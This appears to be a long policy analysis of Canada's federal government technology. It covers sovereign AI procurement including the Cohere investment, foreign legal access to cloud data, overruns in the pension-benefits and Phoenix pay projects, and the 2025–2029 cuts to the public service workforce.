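In many cases, the US government can obtain data that cloud providers store in Canada. In 2018, after Microsoft had resisted a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, even if they store it in another country.

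An American investigator would still need a warrant or another suitable legal order. The investigator could serve a US judge's warrant on Microsoft in the United States, and Microsoft might have to retrieve the file from its server in Canada. No Canadian judge would have to approve the request, and a US court could forbid Microsoft from telling the customer. A separate intelligence law, which Congress has to renew periodically, has let US agencies compel American providers to help collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person.

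In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He also said this had never happened.

Contracts offer some protection. A supplier can promise to store data in Canada, refer requests to the Canadian government, challenge orders it considers improper, and tell the customer about them when the law allows. But a promise to a customer doesn't excuse a company from obeying a valid order.

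Encryption can help more. If the department encrypts its files and keeps the only key, the supplier can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a language model normally has to process readable text. Some chips have a protected area designed to stop even the data centre's operator from seeing the data inside, but the department then has to trust the chip's design and the people who set it up.

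A Canadian company with enough business in the United States can also come under US jurisdiction, and Cohere has long had an office in San Francisco. This is one reason the new definition of a sovereign provider may not be enough to protect data. Geist argues that the definition falls short on data sovereignty and doesn't meet the government's own standard.

The harm a US order for Canadian government data could do depends on the data. An order for a draft of a public web page would do little harm, but one for Canada's negotiating position in a trade dispute could do a great deal. The most sensitive work justifies the cost of running a model on government computers, while a foreign service with good contractual protection may be adequate for routine drafting.

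The strategy also raises the possibility that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw a service. Encrypting data and storing it in Canada don't protect against that. A department would need a copy of its data in a usable format and another system ready to take over.

### What has the government agreed with Cohere?

Most of the federal money for Cohere has been for computing capacity rather than for buying its products. In March 2025 the government announced up to $240 million towards a $725 million computing project, about a third of the cost. Cohere is the main tenant of the Cambridge data centre, which CoreWeave built and operates, according to the Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund* statement.

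The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union that represents many federal technology workers, objects to this arrangement. Its *Privatization with a Canadian Flag* argues that Cohere's reliance on CoreWeave ties public money to an American company. The government describes the project as support for its sovereign computing strategy, but the data centre would not meet the government's new definition of a sovereign provider because its operator is American. However, the computers are in Canada and a Canadian company uses them, so the money did more for domestic AI than the union suggests.

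In August 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. In the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), Lightbound called it "an opportunity to explore" how sovereign AI could improve public services. The memorandum was non-binding, and the government had not yet awarded Cohere any contracts through it, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*.

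Cohere already had some federal business. The Communications Security Establishment had contracted for its services, and the federal industry department used a Cohere model in ParlBrief, a tool that transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told The Logic that year that the public sector was "not a huge piece of our business at present".

On 29 October 2026, Carney announced the largest commitment, a government investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere in return for shares. That is more than the Government Transformation Fund. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will pay in stages and Cohere will report regularly on its commitments. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7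 billion to more computing infrastructure there.

Cohere must also keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, but the published conditions don't require Canadians to own most of the company. The other investors include the American chipmaker Nvidia, Germany's Schwarz Group and Bell Canada, and the financing round could reach $7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). Cohere had announced a merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha in April (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). Canadians may therefore own a smaller share of Cohere even as it grows in Canada.

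The investment gives the government a financial interest in Cohere's success, because a large federal contract would raise Cohere's income and could raise the value of the government's shares. This makes it harder for rivals to believe that officials are comparing products fairly, especially because the head of Digital Transformation Canada used to work for one of Cohere's investors.

### What else has the government bought?

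Like Cohere, Coveo is a Canadian company with a federal agreement. The Quebec company, which makes AI search software, signed a memorandum with Shared Services Canada in December 2025. The Government of Canada (2025) called the agreement a foundation for a "trusted, sovereign AI ecosystem" and mentioned AI agents that could find data, prepare a report and send it to the right people.

The government had awarded more than $520 million in contracts under the Buy Canadian Policy by April 2026, according to BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* (2026). That total covers all kinds of purchases, so it is a poor guide to AI purchases.

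American companies still supply much of the technology that public servants use, including Microsoft 365 and Copilot. The government's first list of approved cloud suppliers for a new purchasing plan included only the Canadian divisions of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. After Canadian companies objected, the government promised them more work, The Peak reports. In *Canada's AI strategy shouldn't include secret Palantir bills*, Vigier argues that the government is already a serious AI customer but "buys American, and it buys quietly". Vigier's main example is Palantir, an American data analysis company.

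It is difficult to measure how much of the money goes abroad. Osman reported in 2025 that the procurement department didn't track the share of contracts going to domestic firms. An analysis found that 91 per cent of recent contracts went to companies with Canadian addresses, but these can include the Canadian branches of American companies.

Few of the big computing announcements of 2026 are purchases for departments. In November the government added $700 million to the Compute Access Fund, bringing it to $1 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*). The fund will cover up to 80 per cent of eligible costs when companies buy computing from Canadian-owned and controlled providers (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). In the strategy, the government does promise a sovereign cloud for its own operations, and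 it plans to use government demand to attract private investment in data centres. The strategy cites proposals for 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030 but gives no price for the computing that departments would use.

### Is it worth buying Canadian?

Supporters say government orders can keep companies in Canada. Grace Lee Reynolds, who heads the Toronto innovation centre MaRS, said growth capital and an anchor customer were "exactly what the startups and scaleups we work with need". A contract can be better for a company than a grant because the company has to make something a customer will use. The public also benefits if a credible Canadian alternative makes Microsoft offer a lower price, even when Microsoft keeps the contract.

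Lower quality may be a bigger drawback of buying Canadian AI than higher prices, since American companies make the strongest general-purpose models. Suppose 100,000 public servants each have an American assistant that costs $500 a year. A Canadian version that costs 10 per cent more would add $5 million to the yearly bill. If it also saved each person ten minutes less a week, they would lose about 770,000 hours a year, worth more than $50 million at $70 an hour. But for simple jobs such as summarising a short report, the two assistants might save the same amount of time, and the government would only pay the extra $5 million.

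The strategy requires the government's AI systems to perform equally well in English and French, and a Canadian company may have more reason than an American one to work on Canadian French. Before they buy, departments can compare a Canadian assistant with an American one by giving both the same real tasks in each language.

Some critics doubt that federal money can close the gap with American companies. In Research Money's *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, a critic named Harrison blames much of the enthusiasm for sovereign AI on companies lobbying for contracts and subsidies. Harrison points out that the American AI company Anthropic raised $85 billion in a single funding round, more than ten times what Cohere hopes to raise. The funding gap is a strong argument against trying to match the best American models at everything, but a weaker one against buying a smaller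 Canadian model for a narrow job, such as sorting confidential documents on a government server.

Favouring domestic suppliers can also provoke other countries. The United States, the European Union and others have complained about Buy Canadian at the World Trade Organization, according to Osman's *Canada's closest trading partners are pushing back against Carney's Buy Canadian policy*. The University of Georgia's *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* (2026) notes that the US government's 2026 report on trade barriers listed Canada's Sovereign Cloud Initiative for the first time. If foreign governments respond by shutting Canadian AI companies out of their own contracts, a company could lose more than it gains from a Canadian federal contract.

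### How has France replaced American tools?

France has gone further than Canada, but it started with simpler software. Its public servants have a government messaging app, Tchap, based on open-source technology. In January 2026 the government announced that its own video meeting service, Visio, would replace Microsoft Teams, Zoom and similar tools across the state by 2027. A French company hosts Visio, and the government expected to save about €1 million a year on licences for every 100,000 users.

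Video meeting software is easier to replace than a leading language model, because good open-source alternatives already exist and a department can switch without converting decades of records. France has also kept some American suppliers. In 2025, its education ministry renewed an agreement worth up to €152 million for Microsoft products.

France's certification for highly secure cloud services, SecNumCloud, is stricter than Canada's new definition in that it limits ownership by companies from outside the European Union. It also requires protection against foreign laws that could apply to the data. Canada could use a similar test for its most sensitive systems and still let departments buy American tools for routine work.

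## How have earlier federal technology programmes turned out?

Two large federal technology projects went wrong in different ways. The replacement for the systems that pay pensions and unemployment benefits works, but may cost almost four times the original estimate. Phoenix, the system that pays federal employees, stayed close to its schedule and budget until it launched, then immediately began paying people the wrong amounts.

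### The benefits system

Employment and Social Development Canada runs three large benefit programmes: Old Age Security, a pension for nearly everyone aged 65 or over; the Canada Pension Plan, which people pay into while they work; and Employment Insurance. Together they pay out more than $160 billion a year. In 2023 the computer systems were roughly 60 years old for Old Age Security, 20 for the Canada Pension Plan and 50 for Employment Insurance. The department has reported more than 400 outages a year.

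In 2017 the department planned to move all three programmes to one modern platform by 2030, for $1.75 billion. It aimed to redesign the services at the same time, to make applying easier and reduce incorrect payments. The table's figures up to 2022 come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 8—The Benefits Delivery Modernization Programme* (2023). The last is from paNOW's *Cost of federal IT project explodes to up to $6.6 billion* (2026).

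| Date | Estimated total cost | Increase since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $1.75 billion | |
| April 2019 | $1.9 billion | 8% |
| October 2021 | $2.2 billion | 26% |
| April 2022 | $2.5 billion | 43% |
| November 2022 (consultants' range) | $2.7 to $3.4 billion | 54% to 94% |
| March 2026 | Up to $6.6 billion | 277% |

The department changed its plan several times. In 2021 it moved Old Age Security ahead of Employment Insurance, because its system was the oldest and seemed most likely to fail. In June 2022 a Treasury Board Secretariat review found the schedules far too optimistic and recommended moving the programmes first and redesigning the services later. The auditors thought this was reasonable, but worried that the department would drop the redesign if money or time ran short. Early in 2023 the department had to adopt stronger security than it had planned.

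In the Government of Canada's *HUMA Committee briefing binder* (2026), jobs minister Patty Hajdu gives three reasons for the higher estimate. Officials had learned how complicated the old systems were, cyber threats had grown, and the project had taken on new work, including the department's 14 call centres. Because of that new work, the first and latest estimates don't cover quite the same project. The auditors add that the first estimate for software and implementation was well below the cost of similar projects elsewhere, so some of the increase corrects an unrealistic starting figure. They also found that the department couldn't say how many positions on the project were vacant.

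The $6.6 billion estimate covers costs up to 2031. By the end of 2025 the department had spent $1.8 billion, slightly more than the whole original estimate, and had fully moved only one of the three programmes. Its spending had averaged about $200 million a year, the same as the yearly average of the new Government Transformation Fund. Spending the remaining $4.8 billion by the end of 2031 would require about $800 million a year, so either spending is about to rise sharply or the final cost will be lower than the estimate.

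The Old Age Security move went fairly well. The department moved 600,000 people with foreign benefits in June 2023, then the other 7.4 million in March 2025. Hajdu says they were all still paid on time, and that this part of the project was "delivered as planned and under budget". She must mean a later plan, because the department had originally hoped to finish in 2023.

New applicants had a harder time. In the first eleven months of 2025-26, the department paid 75.2 per cent of benefits in the first month a person was entitled to them, down from 87.3 per cent in the same period a year earlier. It had 85,537 overdue first applications in late January 2026 and 69,180 at the end of February. The pension was worth up to $742 a month for people under 75, so a delay could be serious for someone with little other income.

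Hajdu says these delays were operational and unrelated to technical faults. That may be true, but the drop came in the year of the move, when staff were still learning the new system. A department can cause delays by introducing software that works well if it doesn't allow enough time and people for the change.

Employment Insurance began moving to the platform in November 2025, starting with the benefit for self-employed people caring for a dying relative. The department planned to move the rest of Employment Insurance by 2028 and finish the whole migration by 2031. On that schedule, the old systems still handle most Employment Insurance claims and the Canada Pension Plan in late 2026.

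### The Phoenix pay system

The federal government began the Phoenix project in 2009 at an initial cost of $309 million, according to iNFOnews' *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system*. The government planned to replace a 40-year-old pay system and move the pay work of 46 departments to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected to save about $70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer people.

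The federal government's plan to modernize its pay system eliminated about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, who process pay and correct mistakes. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), 550 positions at a new centre replaced them, including 460 for pay advisers. The plan therefore relied on software to let each adviser at the centre do the work of more than two and a half previous advisers.

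The software was in trouble well before it launched. In 2012 its builder, IBM, estimated that it would cost $274 million, but the Treasury Board had approved only $155 million for that part of the project. Instead of asking for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 of its functions. They also cut back testing and cancelled a plan to try the system in one department first. In a 2018 audit, Auditor General Michael Ferguson found that they had put schedule and budget ahead of functionality and security, according to GPA's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*.

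Departments began using the Phoenix pay system in February 2016, and employees were soon underpaid, overpaid or not paid at all. Some borrowed money to cover rent or mortgage payments. Many of the pay advisers who might have corrected the errors by hand had already left, and many of their replacements in Miramichi were new to the work. The damage done by the software is hard to separate from that done by the staff cuts, but with the experienced advisers still in place, the government could have fixed mistakes faster or returned to the old system.

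By January 2018, about 630,000 transactions were waiting at the pay centre. The backlog has since shrunk, but in September 2025 the auditors still counted more than 233,000 late transactions, affecting over 133,000 employees. About two-thirds were more than a year old, and 7 per cent were more than six years old.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Human Resources, Skills and Social Development and the Status* (2026) reports 98,000 transactions older than a year in February 2026, down from the auditors' count of about 155,000 five months earlier. However, the auditors' method includes some transactions the department leaves out. The department also stops counting time while it waits for another department to send documents, even though the employee is still waiting.

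The government is now replacing Phoenix with a commercial system, Dayforce. It spent $280 million on finding and preparing a replacement between 2018 and 2023 and budgeted another $566 million into 2027, according to Lethbridge News Now. The preliminary estimate for the whole project is $4.2 billion, almost 14 times the initial cost of Phoenix, excluding what departments will spend on switching over. The ten-year contract with Dayforce is worth about $351 million, or 8 per cent of the estimate. Most of the expense is for other work, such as configuring the software, correcting old records, training staff and running two pay systems during the change.

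The government has learned from Phoenix and will introduce its replacement in three organisations in 2027-28, then move the others in groups. The auditors concluded that the government's management of the project should lead to accurate pay and value for money. But in January 2026, after the audit period, Public Services and Procurement Canada moved the completion date from 2034 to March 2031. The change reduces the cost of running both systems but leaves less time for testing and clearing the backlog. Departments will also switch while their workforces shrink, which creates more pay work because people who leave need final payments.

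### How often do federal projects run late?

The benefits system and Phoenix are famous partly because they went badly, so they may not be typical. *Combined Data*, an online collection of departments' answers to questions in the House of Commons, includes lists of federal technology projects worth more than $1 million from 2016, 2019 and 2022. Each list has between 398 and 495 projects.

Of the 192 projects that appear in at least two lists, 86 per cent had fallen behind their original schedule, 9 per cent were on schedule and 5 per cent were ahead. But a project usually appears twice only if it takes several years. A project that began in 2017 and finished on time in 2018 would not appear at all. So the true share of late projects is probably below 86 per cent, although the lists can't show by how much.

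Smaller projects seem to do better. In the collection, 73 per cent of projects from 2016 and 2019 below $10 million were finished, on schedule or ahead of schedule by 2022, compared with 59 per cent of those between $10 million and $100 million and 39 per cent of larger ones. But large projects take longer, so fewer would have finished by 2022 even if they had all gone well.

Project costs have both risen and fallen. The cost of Transport Canada's plan to move its systems out of old data centres grew from $3.8 million to $31.5 million, and the project ran seven years late. The cost of the border agency's Passenger Protect project fell from $56.9 million to $25.5 million, with no change to its schedule. A lower cost may mean only that a department decided to build less.

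Departments reported all these figures themselves, and two of the biggest technology spenders, National Defence and Shared Services Canada, gave incomplete lists in 2022. The collection also counts an older project as complete if its planned finish date has passed and it no longer appears in the lists.

The border agency's system for collecting import duties shows how misleading this can be. The 2016 list gave a cost of $371.5 million and a completion date of March 2020. By 2019 the date had slipped to July 2021. In 2022 the agency listed a project with a slightly different name and a budget of $31.2 million, so the collection counts it as a new project and the original as complete.

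The agency's customs system, launched in October 2024, cost about $800 million (Smith, 2026, *Canada’s new $800M customs tool is so glitchy that agents are using*). Auditor General Karen Hogan found that it processed import declarations well, but staff needed at least 38 manual workarounds, some of which used the old systems it was meant to replace. The agency expects these workarounds to take at least 92,000 hours a year, about the working time of 50 full-time employees. The system also had a backlog of 4,000 requests for help (The Canadian Press, 2026, *The auditor general just released nine reports*).

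The central government does not closely monitor most federal technology projects. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, departments had about 2,100 active technology projects in May 2023, with a planned cost of $44 billion, and the Treasury Board Secretariat was monitoring 22 of them. Those 22 had a planned cost of $5.1 billion.

A few very large overruns can also hurt a fund more than many small ones. The auditors cite a review by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, in which one in five comparable technology projects went at least 50 per cent over budget. Those projects went over by 107 per cent on average. If the new Canadian fund backed ten projects of $100 million each with the same pattern of overruns, two would go over by about $107 million each. Covering both overruns would take more than a year of the fund's average spending.

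### What can Canada learn from the American and British funds?

The United States created its Technology Modernization Fund in 2017. An agency first submits a short proposal. If a board of government technology experts likes it, the agency prepares a full plan with costs and milestones. The board then recommends which projects to support, and the fund pays in instalments as each project meets its milestones, so it can stop paying if a project is failing.

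Agencies originally had to repay the money, normally within five years. This gave them a reason to choose projects that would save money, but it made the fund unattractive for projects to improve security or public services, which may never produce savings. After Congress added US$1 billion in 2021, many agencies had to repay only part of what they received.

The results have been modest so far. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has repeatedly criticised agencies' estimates of their savings. In December 2023 it reported that projects had planned substantial savings but achieved very little. Many were still under way and hadn't necessarily failed, but their results show that careful selection and staged payments don't guarantee savings within a few years.

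Britain announced a £3.25 billion Transformation Fund in March 2025. Its finance ministry, the Treasury, divides the money among departments and made many of the larger awards in the June 2025 spending review. Departments receive the money as part of their budgets and don't have to repay it. Large projects still need the usual government approvals.

The first awards from the British fund included £42 million for three AI projects and £150 million to help pay for civil servants to leave their jobs. Britain therefore openly linked new technology to staff departures, which Canada's budget doesn't do. Departments have had the money for less than two years, which is too short to tell whether the projects will produce lasting savings.

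Canada has not yet set comparable rules. Paying in stages seems the most useful American feature to copy, because before each payment someone outside the Phoenix project would have had a reason to ask whether the software worked. Full repayment would suit a project such as replacing expensive data centres, but it would discourage departments from improving a passport or pension service. In either case, before a project begins, the fund should record what the service costs and how long people wait for it. Public Services and Procurement Canada had not planned to measure whether processing pay would cost less with Dayforce than with Phoenix until the auditors recommended it.

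### Does AI improve the odds?

AI could make the next projects cheaper than past ones suggest. AI coding tools can read old programs, explain what they do, translate them into newer languages and write tests. One of the main reasons the cost estimate for the benefits programme rose was that officials didn't understand the old systems well enough when they set the price, and these tools would help with that. The Employment Insurance system alone has more than 150 custom-built applications. An AI tool that mapped them in weeks could give the department a much better estimate before it signed a large contract.

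Government evidence on coding tools comes mainly from earlier, weaker versions. In a British trial that ended in early 2025, more than 1,000 technical staff across government used AI coding assistants and estimated that they saved an average of 56 minutes per working day. People aren't always good at judging how much time they save. The tools have also improved greatly since and can now complete long coding tasks largely on their own, so the trial may be a poor guide to how much time they could save today.

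The benefits system gives a rough idea of how much money faster coding could save. By February 2026 the department had spent about $825 million on its five main technology contractors, or about 46 per cent of its $1.8 billion total spending to the end of 2025. If contractors account for the same share of the full $6.6 billion and AI halves their cost, the total would fall to about $5.1 billion. Even if the contractors worked for free, it would still be about $3.6 billion, twice the original estimate. The department's own programmers would also work faster, which would save more, but the contractors' bills include software licences and advice that AI might not make cheaper.

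These savings would be well worth having. But they don't deal with several problems that the auditors found:

- **Complicated rules.** After Phoenix, reviewers said the government should simplify its pay rules before it bought another system. By September 2025 the Treasury Board Secretariat and the unions had agreed on very little beyond some changes to retroactive pay in 2018, so Dayforce is building three additions to handle the existing rules.
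- **Wrong or late information.** In 2024-25, 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic pay or in their pay for temporarily doing a more senior job. In the transactions the auditors checked, about two-thirds of the errors came from data entry and the rest from delays.
- **Poor decisions.** In a project to modernise call centres, Shared Services Canada told bidders to leave out part of the cost of storing data. Bidders and its own advisers warned about the mistake, but it went ahead, and the project cost $52 million, three times its budget.

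AI may make the first of these less important. The three additions to Dayforce should cost about $4 million a year, a small part of a $4.2 billion project, and AI could make such custom software even cheaper. It might then be easier to program an unusual rule than to spend years negotiating its removal. But complicated rules still require managers to report more details correctly, and even though IBM had customised Phoenix, staff had to process some kinds of pay by hand.

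AI could also catch some wrong information, for example by flagging a salary that suddenly doubles. But managers would still have to report changes on time, because AI can't detect that an employee has started a more senior job if the manager doesn't report it until the following month.

AI might have helped Phoenix most in testing. A tool could have created thousands of imaginary employees with unusual shifts, leave and promotions, then compared their pay in the old and new systems. But the executives launched the software despite warnings about it, so more test results would have helped only if someone had been willing to delay the launch because of them.

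Quebec had a similar problem with SAAQclic, its online system for driver's licences and vehicle registration. A public inquiry found in 2026 that the provincial agency in charge had misled ministers about the project's progress and costs. The agency had also launched the whole system at once, and the failures left people queueing outside its offices. AI could help a minister's staff check a project's reports against its code and test results, if the agency gave them access to both.

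In 2026 there was little evidence that AI had changed the results of Canadian projects. Old Age Security staff have a generative AI chatbot to help them with the new system. The government says the chatbot makes them more productive but gives no figure. The pay centre also uses AI, and the auditors reviewed documents about it but did not credit it with any of the reduction in the backlog.

Employment Insurance will be a better test of whether AI helps. The department has to move a large, very old system by 2028, and coding tools are far stronger now than they were for Old Age Security. If AI has made a real difference, the department should be able to finish on time and spend less than it now expects, without making new claimants wait longer for their first payment.

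## How is the public service being cut by 10 per cent?

The 10 per cent cut is measured from March 2024, when the public service peaked at 367,772 people. In Budget 2025 the government set a target of about 330,000 people for 2028-29, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government to cut another 28,000 public service jobs by 2029* (2025). That would be a reduction of about 37,800 people, or 10.3 per cent. The headcount on 31 March 2029 will show whether the government has met its target.

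The government kept the goal in Budget 2026, and its claim to be on track is believable because it was 60 per cent of the way there by March 2026. However, most of that progress came before the savings exercise meant to deliver the cuts had started to reduce departments' budgets.

### How far has the headcount fallen?

The table shows how much the change depends on the starting year. The counts up to 2025 come from the Government of Canada's *Population of the federal public service by tenure*, and the latest from CTV News' *Size of federal public service drops by 12,600 jobs*.

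| March of | Headcount | Change from that year to 330,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 257,034 | 28% increase |
| 2019 | 287,983 | 15% increase |
| 2024 | 367,772 | 10% decrease |
| 2025 | 357,965 | 8% decrease |
| 2026 | 345,282 | 4% decrease |

Carney became prime minister in March 2025, so 8 per cent is the fairest measure of the cut his government will have made if it reaches the target. The headcount fell by 9,807 in the year before that, almost entirely under Justin Trudeau. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat attributes that fall to attrition and an earlier savings exercise. It attributes the fall of 12,683 in 2025-26 to attrition and temporary funding that the government did not renew.

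In September 2026 the parliamentary budget officer released an online tool with a more recent estimate of 344,970 employees in the second quarter of the year. *Federal public service has lost 23,000 staffers in two years* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the tool shows a loss of more than 23,000 people over two years. News reports from the spring gave a smaller fall of about 12,600 because they covered only one year. The March counts show a fall of 22,490 over two years. The remaining difference of about 1,300 is probably because the budget officer compares whole quarters and the secretariat counts people on a single day.

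The new estimate is only 312 below the March count, but departments hire students for the summer, which can offset a fall in other staff.

From March 2026, the government has to shrink the public service by another 15,282 people in three years, or about 5,100 a year. That is less than half the average yearly decrease over the previous two years.

The overall target is a headcount, but the government plans most of its cuts in full-time equivalents, which measure the amount of work people are paid to do. In *Projecting Federal Personnel Expenses*, the Parliamentary Budget Officer explains that headcount includes everyone on the payroll, so two people who each work half-time count as two, but they make only one full-time equivalent. The headcount leaves out employees on unpaid leave, so it falls when someone starts a long leave without resigning.

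### What is the Comprehensive Expenditure Review?

In June 2025 the finance minister and the president of the Treasury Board told their colleagues to find savings of 7.5 per cent for 2026-27, 10 per cent for 2027-28 and 15 per cent for 2028-29. National Defence, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the border agency and the two main intelligence agencies had a target of 2 per cent.

The results are in an annex to Budget 2025, the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive expenditure review* (2025). The amounts are in millions of dollars.

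| Type of saving | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernising government operations | 5,530 | 6,179 | 6,950 |
| Streamlining programme delivery | 161 | 345 | 488 |
| Recalibrating government programmes | 2,863 | 3,856 | 5,404 |
| Total | 8,553 | 10,381 | 12,842 |

Ministers usually cite the last total as "$13 billion a year". It equals 4.9 per cent of direct programme spending, which excludes the largest transfers to people and provinces. That is far below 15 per cent, partly because some organisations had the lower target and the targets don't apply to a department's whole budget. The annex also includes $1.2 billion in 2028-29 from better tax collection, which brings the total to $14 billion.

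In the annex, 58 per cent of the savings in 2028-29 come from running the government more cheaply and 42 per cent from smaller programmes. The programmes' real share is probably higher, because the annex lists savings under "modernising" when a department hasn't divided them by type. For example, that category includes all of the fisheries department's $194 million, even though the department plans to wind down some research and monitoring. It also includes the environment department's $283 million, although that department plans to end some activities.

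The Canadian Press (2025) reports that Michael Sabia, the head of the public service, called the savings target a "big number" and told staff that the government would reduce some programmes and cancel others.

Job cuts account for only part of the savings. The government expects the review to remove 16,000 full-time equivalents. The Canadian Taxpayers Federation's *Federal bureaucracy grew twice as fast as population that pays for it* cites the budget officer's estimate that a full-time employee costs an average of $161,900 a year. At that average, cutting 16,000 would save about $2.6 billion, a fifth of the total savings for 2028-29. Most of the rest has to come from other spending, such as grants, foreign aid, office space, travel and contractors.

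Budget 2025 added a cut of another 12,000 positions through attrition and early retirement, which would bring the total cut after March 2025 to 28,000. The public service shrank by 12,683 in 2025-26, which already covers those 12,000. If the review now removes its full 16,000 and nothing else changes, the public service will end up slightly below 330,000.

### How do people leave?

Departments have cut non-permanent staff first. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, departments that need to save money generally consider ending term, casual and student jobs before permanent ones. The table gives the best available number for each way of shrinking the workforce. The numbers cover different periods and some overlap, so they can't be added together.

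| Method | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ending term contracts | 9,809 | Net fall in term staff over two years, to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Fewer students and casual workers | 6,092 | Net fall over the same two years |
| Early retirement incentive | More than 9,400 | Applicants who met the criteria by September 2026 |
| Workforce adjustment | 4,854 | Employees who had chosen one of their options by 14 October 2026 |
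| Attrition | Not counted separately | 8,334 positions are due to go without workforce adjustment |

**Term contracts.** A term employee works for a fixed period, so a department can cut staff by letting contracts run out. Term employees made up 13 per cent of the public service in March 2024 but 41 per cent of the losses over the next two years. Permanent employees made up 83 per cent of the workforce and a third of the losses. Their number rose by 2,741 in the first of those years and fell only in the second.

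Many term jobs depend on temporary funding, and a department can lose more jobs when that funding expires than it loses to the review. The immigration department expects to lose 1,440 full-time equivalents over three years, mainly because temporary funding is ending, but attributes only 318 to the review, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Here’s where 15,000 federal public service jobs will be cut* (2026). Public Services and Procurement Canada expects to lose 4,520, partly because money to fix the Phoenix pay backlog is running out.

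Forecasts like these are often too low because governments tend to renew temporary funding. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Full-Time Equivalents in the Federal Public Service* reports that departments planned for roughly 31,000 more full-time equivalents in 2025-26 than they had forecast a year earlier.

The early retirement incentive lets employees retire early without the usual reduction in their pension. They must be at least 50, or 55 if they belong to the pension plan's newer group of members, and have worked for the government for at least ten years. About 68,000 people received letters saying they might be eligible, and 10,006 applied. The last possible retirement date is 20 January 2027, and the government has no plans for a second round.

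If 9,400 people leave under the incentive and departments don't replace them, that would cover more than 60 per cent of the remaining reduction of 15,282. The government expected the programme to cost $1.5 billion over five years, or about $160,000 for each person who leaves. Some of them would have retired before 2029 anyway, so the incentive would cause fewer than 9,400 additional departures, and there will be fewer retirements to rely on afterwards.

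Suppose a department uses workforce adjustment to remove three of ten analysts who do similar work at the same level. It first tells all ten they may lose their jobs, then gives them at least 30 days to volunteer to leave. If four volunteer, the three with the most seniority can go. If only two volunteer, managers assess the other eight and keep seven.

The eighth analyst may get a guarantee of a reasonable job offer elsewhere in the core public service. Otherwise, the analyst chooses between 12 months of priority for other government jobs and a lump sum for resigning. The lump sum can come with an education allowance, with or without up to two years of unpaid leave.

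This process explains why departments send far more warning letters than there are jobs at stake. By 14 October 2026, they had sent employees 26,514 letters about 10,202 occupied positions, according to the Government of Canada's *Workforce reductions in the federal public service*. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, sent almost seven letters for every non-executive position it planned to eliminate this way.

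Of the 4,854 employees who had chosen an option, 89 per cent took one of the lump-sum packages and 11 per cent took the year of job priority. Managers had finished assessing 1,599 people competing to stay, of whom 479 (30 per cent) lost. Another 1,560 were still waiting. So far, many more people have accepted money to leave than have lost a competition for their own job, though a person who volunteers after a warning letter may not feel they chose freely.

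Departments expect to remove 8,334 of the non-executive positions due for elimination, or 46 per cent, without workforce adjustment. Some were already vacant, and others will be removed when their holders leave. This is the closest measure of attrition, because the official figures on the review don't count ordinary retirements and resignations separately.

Departments have now identified 18,809 positions for elimination, including executive positions, which is more than the 16,000 full-time equivalents the review was meant to remove. The cuts haven't necessarily grown, because the total counts each vacant or part-time position as one. It also includes 5,411 positions at Employment and Social Development Canada, whose plan attributed only 1,500 full-time equivalents to the review. The total excludes the Canada Revenue Agency and other separate employers.

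### Which departments and regions are losing most?

The Canada Revenue Agency lost 3,725 people in 2025-26 and Employment and Social Development Canada more than 3,600. Together, these losses equal 58 per cent of the net fall in staff across the government. The Public Health Agency of Canada lost 495 people, but that was 15 per cent of its staff. National Defence grew by 2,717 civilians, or 9 per cent, so other departments have to shrink by more than the overall target.

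The review will spread the next cuts differently. This table, based on the October data, compares some of the departments.

| Department | Positions to go | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Canada | 377 | 21% |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 946 | 14% |
| Natural Resources Canada | 807 | 13% |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | 5,411 | 13% |
| Statistics Canada | 900 | 12% |
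| Canada Border Services Agency | 386 | 2% |

The government also wants to remove 1,000 of about 9,400 executive positions within two years. The secretariat says that the ratio of executives to employees has risen since 2018 and that fewer layers of management would speed up decisions.

The Ottawa-Gatineau area lost 5.1 per cent of its federal employees (7,830 people) in 2025-26, while the rest of the country lost 2.4 per cent. The year before, the capital lost 1 per cent and the rest of the country 3.9 per cent, so over the two years both lost about 6 per cent. The cuts affect Ottawa more because so many of its residents work for the government. It could also end up losing a larger share of its federal jobs than other places, since many of the positions now due to be cut are in policy and administration, which are concentrated in the capital.

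### Are women losing more jobs than men?

The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC) found that 71 per cent of the 14,000 members who had received warning letters were women. Women make up 56 per cent of the public service, according to *Federal union says women overrepresented in public service job cuts* (Pringle, 2026).

That comparison isn't quite fair, because PSAC represents many clerical and service workers, and women may make up much more than 56 per cent of its members. A better test would compare the members who got letters with all the union's members in the same departments. The union's sample covers about half of all letters. If women received about 40 per cent of the other half, their share of all letters would match their share of the workforce.

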